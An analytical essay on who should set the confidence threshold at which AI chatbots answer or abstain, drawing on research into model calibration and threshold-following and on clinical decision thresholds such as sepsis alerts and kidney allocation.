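OpenAI and Anthropic both let deployers change many default behaviours, and let users change some of them within the deployer's limits. (OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer" and Anthropic calls it an "operator".) A hospital could therefore instruct its chatbot to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. But the model may not follow the instruction, as tests by Kalai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues showed.

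### From pure deference to one fixed profile

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) asked how much of the choice of risk tolerance a developer should keep when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that acts for people with little supervision. OpenAI funded their study, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*.

They begin with two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another. Their favorite takes no reservations, and both put the chance of getting a table at 50%. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the other restaurant. Nate and Kate have the same preferences and beliefs but different attitudes to risk.

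Under one model, an agent is a proxy that should copy its user's attitude to risk, much as a personal assistant tries to act as the employer would. Under the other, it is an off-the-shelf tool whose risk attitude the developer sets or tightly limits, and users choose among finished products, as savers choose among pension funds. The proxy model suits people who care about how an agent pursues their goals as well as whether it succeeds. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and happens to win. The client may still object to the gamble even though it made money.

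They describe seven arrangements between full control by the user and full control by the developer. The table applies each to the hospital's chatbot, starting with the one that gives the developer the least control.

| Arrangement | What it could mean for a confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | The chatbot estimates the threshold each user would choose and applies it |
| Deference with guardrails | It does the same, but never goes below 0.8 on medicines |
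| Partially calibrated defaults | It starts at 0.9 and can drop to 0.8 for a user who often asks for a best guess |
| Calibration to demographic information | It uses the threshold that people of the user's age usually prefer |
| Menu of fixed profiles | The user picks "cautious", "standard" or "best guess" |
| Fixed profiles adjusted to the domain | The developer sets 0.95 for medicines and 0.6 for parking |
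| One fixed profile | The developer sets 0.9 for everyone and every question |

Training with a single penalty falls in the last row. Users have no more say under the option in the row above, but it may work better for patients than a menu would, because a wrong answer about blood thinners can do much more harm than one about parking. Demographic calibration looks like the weakest of the seven for a hospital. Two people of the same age can differ as much as Nate and Kate, and neither would know why the chatbot treated them that way.

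Pure deference also requires a good measurement of each user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that developers can get one from hypothetical bets, because people's choices change with the measurement method and the size of the stakes.

The case for proxies is somewhat weaker when a system only answers questions. An agent that sends emails in someone's name represents that person to others, so it should act as they would. A chatbot that tells a woman about ibuprofen is closer to a tool, because it doesn't represent anyone and she can still decide what to do with the answer. But she can't weigh an answer that the chatbot withholds, so the developer who sets the threshold still makes part of her decision.

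The distinction between stakes and attitudes to risk also applies to thresholds. The threshold formula uses expected values, which suits someone who is neutral about risk. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability. If the probability of being right is p, that weight might be p². When a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, answering is then better if p² − (1 − p²) is above zero, so p must be above about 0.71. A risk-neutral person with the same stakes would accept 0.5. If a wrong answer is worth −9 instead, caution raises the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.95.

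The seven arrangements divide control between the developer and the user and leave out the hospital. The hospital might choose one profile from the developer's menu for all its patients and give them no choice.

### Buchak's Risk Principle

A developer usually doesn't know how cautious a user is. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, as Clatterbuck and colleagues present it, someone deciding for another person should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, unless they know the person's attitude is different. Someone deciding for a group should follow the most cautious of its reasonable members.

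In Buchak's carpool example, a driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken needs everyone's permission to drive the passengers anyway. The driver doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that every passenger would rather have taken the risk. This seems to support a high default threshold for a chatbot.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client reduces the client's chance of getting rich as well as the chance of a loss, and the client can reasonably complain. Giving losses priority over missed gains already assumes a strong aversion to risk, so it can't justify one. Buchak defends the priority only by appealing to ordinary moral judgement.

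The same loss occurs with the hospital's 1,000 questions. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to suit the most cautious patient prevents 75 wrong answers, but it also withholds correct answers from 175 people.

A further difficulty for chatbots is that "I don't know" is not always the cautious choice. In the carpool, the safe option adds a few minutes to the trip, but the family on Sunday night has nobody to call. Using the earlier figures (1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and −2 for none), a risk-neutral family would want an answer at a confidence of 0.8.

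Now suppose the family is cautious and squares the probability of the better outcome, so that 0.8 counts as 0.64. Answering is worth 0.64 × 1 − 0.36 × 9 = −2.6. If abstaining means a painful night, a certain loss of 2, the family should prefer "I don't know", as expected from the Risk Principle.

But going a night without advice may also be risky. Perhaps there is an 80% chance that the pain passes and a 20% chance that the father takes something worse, at a loss of 10. The average loss is still 2, but the cautious value is now −0.36 × 10 = −3.6, so the same cautious family should want the answer. To apply the principle properly, a developer has to consider what people do after the chatbot abstains. A high default threshold is easy to defend if most of them phone a pharmacist, but if they guess, it may expose them to more risk than the chatbot's answer would.

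The words "within reason" also leave the developer to decide how cautious the system should be. Squaring the probability raises the threshold, and cubing it would raise it further. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a developer's own attitude to risk affects which default it picks, including how it weighs the chance of harming users against the chance of disappointing them.

### What developers know and what they want

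The best argument for letting the developer choose the threshold is that it can measure the effects. It can train the same model with several penalties, as Wei and colleagues did, and count the errors at each setting over thousands of questions. A hospital with a finished product can test it, but usually can't retrain it. However, the developer doesn't know how much an error would harm a particular patient. It also has its own interest in how often the model answers, because users who keep getting "I don't know" may quickly switch to a competitor but may never notice a plausible falsehood.

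*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how developers weigh such interests. It reports interviews with 35 IBM developers, each of whom had worked on risks in an agentic product. The developers marked which risks were relevant to their product before the interview, then ranked five of them during it and explained the order.

Their explanations mostly concerned the product. Fourteen mentioned how well the agent did its task, 13 whether users would adopt it, 12 failures after launch, 11 compliance with regulations and 9 the priorities of clients or the business. Broader harms, such as job losses, got less attention. When asked what stood in the way of reducing risks, 22 mentioned engineering costs, 12 a loss of performance and 10 competing business priorities. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".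 Abstention restricts a chatbot in a similar way, since the customer gets nothing from a question it declines.

Commercial interest doesn't always favour answering. A developer whose agent handled questions about credit cards said that false statements there were not "just a silly mistake", because they could break regulations and cost users heavily. Other developers worried that unreliable behaviour would drive users away. The interviews suggest that developers take errors seriously when a client, a regulator or a user is likely to notice them. They have less reason to act on an error that harms someone who is neither a client nor a user, such as the father who never saw the chatbot.

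One developer did set a minimum performance of 80% for an agent that maintained computer systems, saying that below this level the agent was "actively harming your system rather than helping". This is a floor for average performance rather than a confidence threshold, but the developer chose it by considering the harm that errors would cause. That harm was to the client's computers, which the developer understood well, whereas a company that builds a general chatbot has no comparable knowledge of the father's health.

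The study covers a single company, and its subjects built agents rather than chatbots. The counts are of people who raised a theme in conversation, so we can't infer from them how common a view is among developers in general, or what any of the subjects would do with a threshold. The counts are more informative about responsibility. Fifteen of the 35 subjects described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. One, who called themselves "the tech guy", said the organisation was responsible for whatever they couldn't make reproducible.

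Often, one company trains the language model behind a hospital chatbot with a fixed penalty, another company builds the chatbot, and the hospital puts it on a website. The first company may expect its customers to adjust the threshold, while the hospital may assume that experts have already chosen a suitable one. The chatbot then answers patients' questions about medicines using a threshold of 0.5 that nobody chose for that purpose.

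## Thresholds set by the user

Someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache knows how bad it is, whether a pharmacy is open nearby, and what they will do if the chatbot says "I don't know". The developer knows none of this. It seems natural to give the chatbot a setting for how sure it must be before it answers, and to let the person with the headache choose it. The argument runs as follows:

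1. The user bears the consequences of the answer.
2. The user knows the stakes, meaning how much harm an error would do and how much an answer would help.
3. With a control that works, the user can turn this knowledge into a confidence threshold.
4. People should make the decisions whose consequences they bear, if they are able to.
5. So the user should set the threshold.

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the weight autonomy deserves here depends on why people care about risk. If a user is cautious only to get good results, a developer could override the user's threshold whenever its own choice gave better ones. If the user also values caution for its own sake, like the client whose adviser gambled and won, overriding the threshold is a loss even when the results are better.

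### Asking for a threshold in words

The simplest control is an instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how four models respond to such an instruction. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models first had to pick an answer. From these responses the researchers derived a measure of confidence, which they calibrated on 1,000 other questions. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and instructions that urged caution ("better to be safe than sorry") but gave no number.

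Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, got 41.6% of the questions right and 31.2% wrong, and abstained on the rest. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39%. With the same instructions, this threshold was about 68% for Qwen 80B, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. When a user asks a model to be careful, the threshold therefore depends on the model, and Gemma gave some answers that were more likely to be wrong than right.

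Kumaran and colleagues next stated thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The wording they used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, tried them all, and kept the one that produced the most abstention at 100%. Few users would go to this trouble, and a user who typed the original wording would have set a threshold that had almost no effect.

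With the new wording, Gemma abstained more as the threshold rose, but one extra point of confidence offset only 0.66 of a point of threshold. The equation that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to Gemma's choices implies that, on a question of average difficulty, Gemma switches from usually abstaining to usually answering at about 31% confidence when the user sets a threshold of 30%, about 61% when the threshold is 50%, and about 91% when it is 70%. At thresholds above roughly 76%, Gemma would usually abstain even if it were certain.

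GPT-4o gave its own confidence 1.8 times the weight of the threshold. As Moon points out, it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a calibrated best guess always has a confidence of at least 25%, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question. DeepSeek weighted the two almost equally, but it switched from answering to abstaining more gradually than the other three models. None of the four models is among today's leading ones, though the newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained too little at high thresholds.

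Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

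A model might ignore the threshold because it can't judge its own answers. Moon tested this by giving models a candidate answer, the threshold, and a statement such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". The models then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037, so they barely compared the two numbers even when given both.

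Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones. When they strengthened the pattern, abstention fell to 7%, and when they reversed it, abstention rose to 66.5%. A better control could use this signal, at least in Gemma, but the difficulty is connecting it to the number the user types.

### Why training on the threshold failed at first

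An obvious remedy is to train the model to follow the user's threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, under the name Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt, and scored the answer with the exam marking described earlier, in which the penalty for an error depends on t. If the training had worked, one model could have served every user.

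On competition mathematics problems, the trained model's abstentions and errors hardly changed with the threshold. It also abstained at a threshold of zero, where it should have answered everything. Wu and colleagues blamed noise from training on many thresholds at once. They had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence and used a separate rule to compare that confidence with the threshold.

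In October 2026, He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in the training method, which is called group relative policy optimisation. As in the training by Wei and colleagues, the method compares each response's reward with the average for its group. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. This division erases the difference between thresholds.

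Suppose a group of eight responses contains four wrong answers and four that say "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.5, an error earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention a score of +1 and each error −1. At a threshold of 0.9, an error earns −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the scores are again +1 and −1. The higher penalty therefore doesn't push the model any harder towards abstaining.

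The threshold is also lost in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and the model learns nothing from groups in which every response earns the same reward. Some information about the threshold remains only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions. He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Doubling the group size to 16 responses did not solve the problem.

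Their own method, reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets (RLEC), subtracts the average but leaves out the division. In the example, the abstentions then score +0.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and +4.5 at 0.9, so training reinforces abstaining nine times as strongly at the stricter threshold.

Without the division, questions with high targets have such large penalties that they can dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)^b. Setting b to 0 leaves the rewards unchanged, while setting it to 1 limits every penalty to at most 1. As with the scales compared earlier, the multiplication doesn't affect when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With b fixed at 0, abstention rates swung sharply during training, and with b fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish between the targets. RLEC raises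 b steadily from 0 to 1, so the model learns to distinguish between them early and training becomes more stable later.

### What RLEC achieved

He et al. trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on questions with accompanying passages. They tested targets from 0 to 0.9 on eight sets of questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Results for Explicit Risk Thresholding, which they trained for comparison, barely changed.

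RLEC's control therefore works, but it doesn't deliver the accuracy the user requests. A user who asked the 4B model for 90% accuracy would have got about 19 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 10.

He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over the ten targets. The table gives this shortfall in percentage points, along with accuracy when the model has to answer every question.

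| Questions | 4B: accuracy | 4B: shortfall | 30B: accuracy | 30B: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 0.0 | 94.8% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 70.5% | 0.0 | 78.6% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 19.8% | 9.0 | 27.3% | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions with passages) | 67.6% | 1.0 | 66.6% | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67.4% | 1.5 | 76.7% | 0.2 |
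| GPQA (difficult science) | 36.2% | 15.7 | 47.1% | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 14.2% | 25.9 | 20.0% | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 4.8% | 38.1 | 8.3% | 36.8 |
| All questions pooled | 57.4% | 1.3 | 64.1% | 0.1 |

The 4B model's pooled shortfall of 1.3 points looks small because it includes low targets that almost any model would meet. The shortfall adds up to 13 points over ten targets, and about nine of these come from the target of 0.9. The 30B model did much better. Its total shortfall was about one point across all ten targets, so it came close to 90% when asked for 90%.

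Pooling the results hides how poorly the 30B model did on obscure facts. A model whose answers were all wrong would have an average shortfall of 45 points, the average of the ten targets. The 30B model's shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified was 36.8 points, roughly what one would expect if 9% of its answers were right whatever target the user set. When it had to answer every question, it got 8.3% right. It abstained far more than a version trained only to be correct, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. On both sets of factual questions, it scored worse than if it had always abstained.

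He and colleagues explain that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which limits how well the model can separate questions it can answer from those it can't. Missing knowledge accounts for the low accuracy, but not for why the model answered when it could have said "I don't know". Its training may be part of the reason, because it included no questions that required recalling obscure facts without a passage. Many questions about medicines depend on recalling a fact, so a patient shouldn't expect the control to work as well on those questions as it does on school mathematics.

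A separate program can also compare the model's confidence with the user's threshold and withhold answers that fall below it. Raising the threshold can then only remove answers, but the threshold is only accurate if the model's confidence is well calibrated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used Qwen3-14B to compare this approach with training the model itself. Training on thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 brought no consistent gain at 0.65 and 0.85. The training used the same rewards as RLEC with b fixed at 1, which may have contributed to this result.

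A separately trained checker did better than a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. When the researchers reused the TriviaQA calibration on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the checker scored worse than always abstaining. Moon had the same difficulty moving an external threshold from TriviaQA to a different set of questions. A company could therefore give users a dial that makes a chatbot more or less cautious, but it couldn't honestly label a setting "90%" without testing it on the kind of question its users ask.

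### Whether people can name their own threshold

Even if a threshold setting works perfectly, the user still has to pick a number, which means judging how many correct answers it takes to make up for one error. Few people think this way when they ask about a headache, and a user who picks 99% because it sounds sensible may get almost no answers.

A chatbot could instead infer the threshold from a user's choices between imaginary gambles, as economists do when they measure attitudes to risk. In a 2002 experiment described by Clatterbuck and colleagues, the economists Holt and Laury offered people ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone interested only in average winnings would take the safer lottery four times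 and then switch. Between 56% and 81% of participants, depending on the version of the experiment, kept choosing the safer lottery for longer.

People were more cautious when Holt and Laury paid out the winnings than when the choices were hypothetical. Larger prizes also made people more cautious, but only when the money was real. Holt and Laury concluded that people typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk. Someone who fills in a chatbot's settings page is making a hypothetical choice, and may set a lower threshold than they would want when deciding whether to take a medicine.

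The risk tolerance people report also depends on how they are asked. People seem much more averse to risk when they name a price for selling a lottery ticket than when they name a price for buying one. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method. On a settings page, users might therefore choose a different threshold when asked "how many correct answers would you give up to avoid one error?" than when asked "how many errors would you accept to get more answers?"

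A person's attitude to risk also varies between areas of life. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans on their willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money. The correlations between areas were about 0.5, and a single trait explained about 60% of the variation. Someone who takes chances on restaurants may be careful with medicines, so a single threshold for all topics would often be wrong.

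These studies concern money and general attitudes, so they don't show how far a user's chosen threshold would be from the best one. They do suggest asking users for a rough answer instead of an exact threshold. Dohmen and colleagues found that asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 predicted fairly well how they behaved in experiments with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using such a question to sort users into five groups, from those who would arrive six hours before an international flight to those who would arrive one hour before. The system could then adjust to what a user does in one area, such as travel, without making the same adjustment for health.

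Adjusting a threshold to the user's behaviour is harder for a medical chatbot than for a travel assistant. A travel assistant can detect whether its user missed a flight, but a chatbot rarely receives data on whether a patient followed its answer, and the patient may never learn that the answer was wrong.

People can also want incompatible things. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a saver who prefers the safest option for every investment but also wants to be sure of a comfortable retirement. Choosing the safest option each time would probably leave the saver with much less money. Similarly, a user with a threshold of 0.95 may accept each "I don't know" as reasonable and still conclude after a year that the chatbot is useless. Respecting the user's wishes therefore requires deciding which of them should count.

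A rough choice by the user can be better than a precise choice by somebody who doesn't know the stakes. The two families asking about ibuprofen and a blood thinner had ideal thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7. Both would do better choosing between those two settings than sharing a threshold of 0.8, as long as each picked the right one. If they mixed them up, both would do worse than at 0.8.

### A child's dose

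A parent who asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a four-year-old knows the child's weight, what the child has already taken, and whether there is anyone to call. But the child bears the risk of a wrong dose. The parent's right to choose how much risk to accept comes from a duty to look after the child rather than from the parent's own autonomy, so it doesn't extend to the foolish risks adults may take when treating themselves.

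Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to the child, an error −9 and no answer 0. The threshold that suits the child is then 0.9. If the parent also counts the trouble of going out to find a pharmacist as a loss of 3, the threshold falls to (9 − 3)/(1 + 9), or 0.6. At a confidence of 0.8, the system would answer under the parent's threshold but not under the child's. That answer saves the parent a trip by putting the child at risk, and its expected value to the child is −1.

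Another family may have a child who is getting worse and no pharmacist within reach. If the harm to that child from going without an answer is 3, the right threshold is 0.6. Both parents would choose the same setting, and the chatbot can't reliably tell them apart.

A parent who sees "I don't know" can look for help elsewhere, but a wrong dose comes with no warning. This supports letting parents make the chatbot as cautious as they like while limiting how far they can lower its threshold, as a developer's guardrail would. The limit would still hurt the family without a pharmacist, unless the chatbot also directed them to someone they could call at midnight.

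A careful parent mainly needs to know how likely a dose is to be dangerously high, and no threshold for how often answers are correct can show that. A dose that is slightly too small and one that is ten times too large both count as wrong, although the second is far more dangerous. At a confidence of 0.9, the remaining 10% could consist entirely of either error.

### A threshold of zero, published

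A user might set the threshold to zero, ask 1,000 questions about medicines, and publish all the answers on a website that earns money from advertisements. If the chatbot's confidence is the same as in the hospital example, about 210 of the pages would be wrong, compared with about 30 at a threshold of 0.9. A wrong page earns as much as a correct one, so any answer is worth more to the publisher than "I don't know".

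A publisher can set a low confidence threshold for the AI answers it puts on its pages, knowing exactly what is at stake for the business. The control works perfectly, but the argument from autonomy fails because other people bear the consequences. Readers never see the threshold, and a page based on a confidence of 0.3 looks the same as one based on 0.95. A better control or clearer information about error rates would only help the publisher do this more efficiently.

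One could object that the harm comes from publishing the answers rather than from the setting. A threshold of zero has honest uses, such as counting a model's errors or giving a student a guess to compare with their own. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, but such a car would endanger strangers immediately, whereas a chatbot's guess harms nobody until someone acts on it or passes it on. This is a good reason to allow a threshold of zero in private and to hold publishers responsible for what they publish. A user who chose zero also has little ground to complain that the chatbot wasn't careful enough, because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues note, responsibility shifts from the developer towards the user when a system adopts the user's attitude to risk.

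Holding the publisher responsible doesn't help a reader who has already taken the wrong dose, and the publisher may be anonymous. A developer could set a limit based on what it can observe, for example by refusing to apply a threshold of zero to hundreds of medical questions from one account. That would stop the website with little effect on the student. But no limit on volume would stop a parent from copying a single wrong dose into a group chat, which also exposes other people's children to a risk their families didn't choose.

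## Thresholds set by the deployer: clinical decision support

A hospital knows things that its software supplier and patients can't easily find out, such as how many nurses are on duty tonight and whether a pharmacist will answer the phone on a Sunday. The two families who asked about ibuprofen and a blood thinner needed different thresholds because only one had somebody to call. That family needed 0.9 and the other needed 0.7. A hospital could come close to serving both, without asking either to pick a number, by running its chatbot at 0.9 while its pharmacy is open and at 0.7 when it is closed.

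Hospitals have had more practice with clinical decision support, software that helps doctors and nurses decide what to do for a patient. Much of this software predicts an event, so the hospital sets a decision cut-off instead of a confidence threshold. The same kind of reasoning about the consequences of errors applies to both.

### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to treat before they are sure of the diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), worked out how sure they need to be. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treating is better than not treating when

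pB > (1 − p)H

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + H) > H, so the doctor should treat when

p > H/(B + H)

Suppose immediate antibiotics benefit a patient with sepsis nine times as much as they harm a patient without it. With H = 1 and B = 9, the treatment threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

The formula can also be used to find the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A doctor who treats at a threshold of 10% acts as if one missed case were as bad as nine needless treatments. At 5% the ratio is 19 to one, and at 20% it is four to one.

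Pauker and Kassirer also considered doctors who can order a test first. The doctor should then do nothing below one threshold, treat immediately above a second, higher threshold, and test in between. Suppose a blood test detects 80% of sepsis cases, wrongly flags 10% of other patients, and causes 0.05 units of harm through delay and discomfort. Testing is better than doing nothing when 0.8 × 9p − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05 is above zero, or when p exceeds about 2%. Treating immediately is better than testing when p exceeds about 31%. A patient with a 15% chance of sepsis should therefore have the test, even though 15% would be high enough to justify treatment if no test existed.

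### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. Its first sepsis model was a regression model that used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It calculated a score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With a cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false alarms.

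Doctors would have learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the 843 stays involved a patient who had not received timely antibiotics. A doctor who checked every patient with an alert would have found one such case for about every 38 patients checked.

Timing explains part of the problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Using predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%. It fell to 47% when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act, for example by ordering a blood culture. Some of the model's apparent accuracy came from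 data that doctors had created because they already suspected sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Both Michigan studies used data from before that release, so they cannot show how well a retrained model performs. Still, a hospital shouldn't take a supplier's accuracy figures and recommended cut-off on trust, since Wong and colleagues found considerably worse performance than Epic had reported.

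### Whether an alert is worth having

Sensitivity and false alarms don't tell a hospital whether to switch an alert on. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin combined them with the treatment threshold in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). If a hospital acts on a predicted risk above t, the net benefit of an alert for n patients is

net benefit = (correct alerts)/n − (false alarms)/n × t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) is Pauker and Kassirer's H/B, the harm of acting needlessly divided by the benefit of acting when it is needed. At t = 10% the weight is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct alert. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t and compares it with the net benefit of acting on every patient and of acting on none.

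Wong and colleagues' counts come to about 66 cases of sepsis per 1,000 stays, with 22 correct alerts and 159 false alarms. Suppose each alert brings a doctor to the bedside. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 stays for hospitals that would send a doctor at a risk of 5%, 10% or 15%. (A full decision curve would also change the alert score with t, whereas the score here stays at 6.)

| Risk that justifies a visit | Never visit | Visit after an alert | Visit every patient |
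|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 4.2 | −37.4 |
| 15% | 0 | −6.2 | −98.4 |

At a cut-off of 10%, the alert is as useful as one that finds about four cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. At 15%, the hospital would do better to switch it off. At 5%, missing a case is serious enough that doctors should visit every patient, whether or not the alert fires. Using the alert is better than visiting everyone or switching it off only for hospitals whose cut-off is between about 5.4% and 12.1%.

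This calculation favors the alert because it counts an alert as useful even if the patient is already on antibiotics. If only the 183 late or untreated cases count, using the alert is better than having no alert only when a 2.6% chance of finding such a case justifies a visit.

### Why hospitals choose different cut-offs

Two hospitals can agree on how bad sepsis is and still need different cut-offs. If one has a spare nurse on each ward, a false alarm takes a few minutes of that nurse's time. If the other has no spare nurses, the nurse who answers the alarm may have to leave a patient who is struggling to breathe. The harm of a needless visit, H, is larger in the second hospital, so its cut-off should be higher.

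Patients also differ between hospitals. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the Epic model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it better at some hospitals than at others. A hospital's patients can also change quickly. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The Michigan hospital turned its alert off that April. A supplier that sets one cut-off for hundreds of hospitals could hardly have reacted so fast to conditions in each.

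When there are too many alerts, staff start to ignore them (alert fatigue). Suppose a stricter cut-off gives 100 alerts per 1,000 stays, of which 15 are correct. For a hospital that would act at a risk of 5%, the net benefit of this cut-off is 15 − 85/19, or about 10.5, which is less than the 13.5 for the looser cut-off in the table. But if staff respond to 90% of the alerts under the stricter cut-off and only 60% under the looser one, the net benefit falls to about 9.5 for the stricter cut-off and 8.1 for the looser one. The stricter cut-off is then better, but only someone who can observe how staff respond to alerts can determine this.

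How a hospital responds to the score matters as much as the score itself. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of the Epic model with 598 patients in an emergency department in Cleveland. For half of them, both the doctor and a pharmacist received the alert. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. The model had added little in Michigan's records, but it apparently helped in Cleveland, where someone had the job of acting on it. Patients arriving at an emergency department also differ from those on a ward, which may explain part of the difference.

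When hospitals set their own alert thresholds, patients with the same score can receive different care. A patient with a score of 6 gets a visit in a hospital that alerts at 5 but not in one across town that alerts at 8, even if her illness and wishes are the same. This difference is easiest to defend when it reflects the best use of each hospital's staff, since a single threshold for both would leave staff ignoring alerts at one or nurses idle at the other.

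That defence justifies different cut-offs, but not the differences in staffing behind them. If poorer areas have fewer nurses per patient, hospitals there will sensibly choose higher cut-offs and miss more sepsis, among people who may already be in worse health. A common cut-off would not give those hospitals more nurses, so a regulator who wanted similar care for similar patients would probably achieve more by setting a minimum for staff than by setting one for alerts.

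### Kidneys: decide or defer

The sepsis alert always gives a yes or no, but a system for allocating donated kidneys can also pass the decision to a person. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on American records in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*. The likely deployers are organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from people who have died and offer them to patients on the waiting list.

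National rules set the order in which patients are offered a kidney, but the kidney deteriorates while patients and their doctors decline it. Almost 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. An organisation that expects a kidney to go unused can offer it out of sequence to someone likely to accept it, passing over people higher on the list.

Pollack and colleagues predict the probability p that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. They assign a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, where it may go to waste, and a cost of β to moving an easily placed kidney out of sequence, which is unfair to the people passed over. Staying in sequence has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it has an expected cost of βp. The kidney should stay in sequence when 1 − p is at most βp, which means

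p ≥ 1/(1 + β)

For most of the study, β is 0.5, which gives a cut-off of two-thirds. Saving a kidney then counts twice as much as keeping to the queue. If the two counted equally, β would be 1 and the cut-off would be one-half.

The system estimates p with two models made of readable rules, such as "donor's kidney score above 90.5 and scarring above 20%". Each model produces a 99% confidence interval and recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the cut-off. The system decides if both models recommend the same action, or if one recommends an action and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they recommend different actions.

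This differs from abstaining below a confidence threshold. Suppose a kidney's probability of early acceptance is between 50% and 60%. The outcome is very uncertain, but the system still decides because every value in the interval is below two-thirds and leads to the same action. It would defer if the interval ran from 60% to 90%, which includes two-thirds, even though early acceptance would be much more likely.

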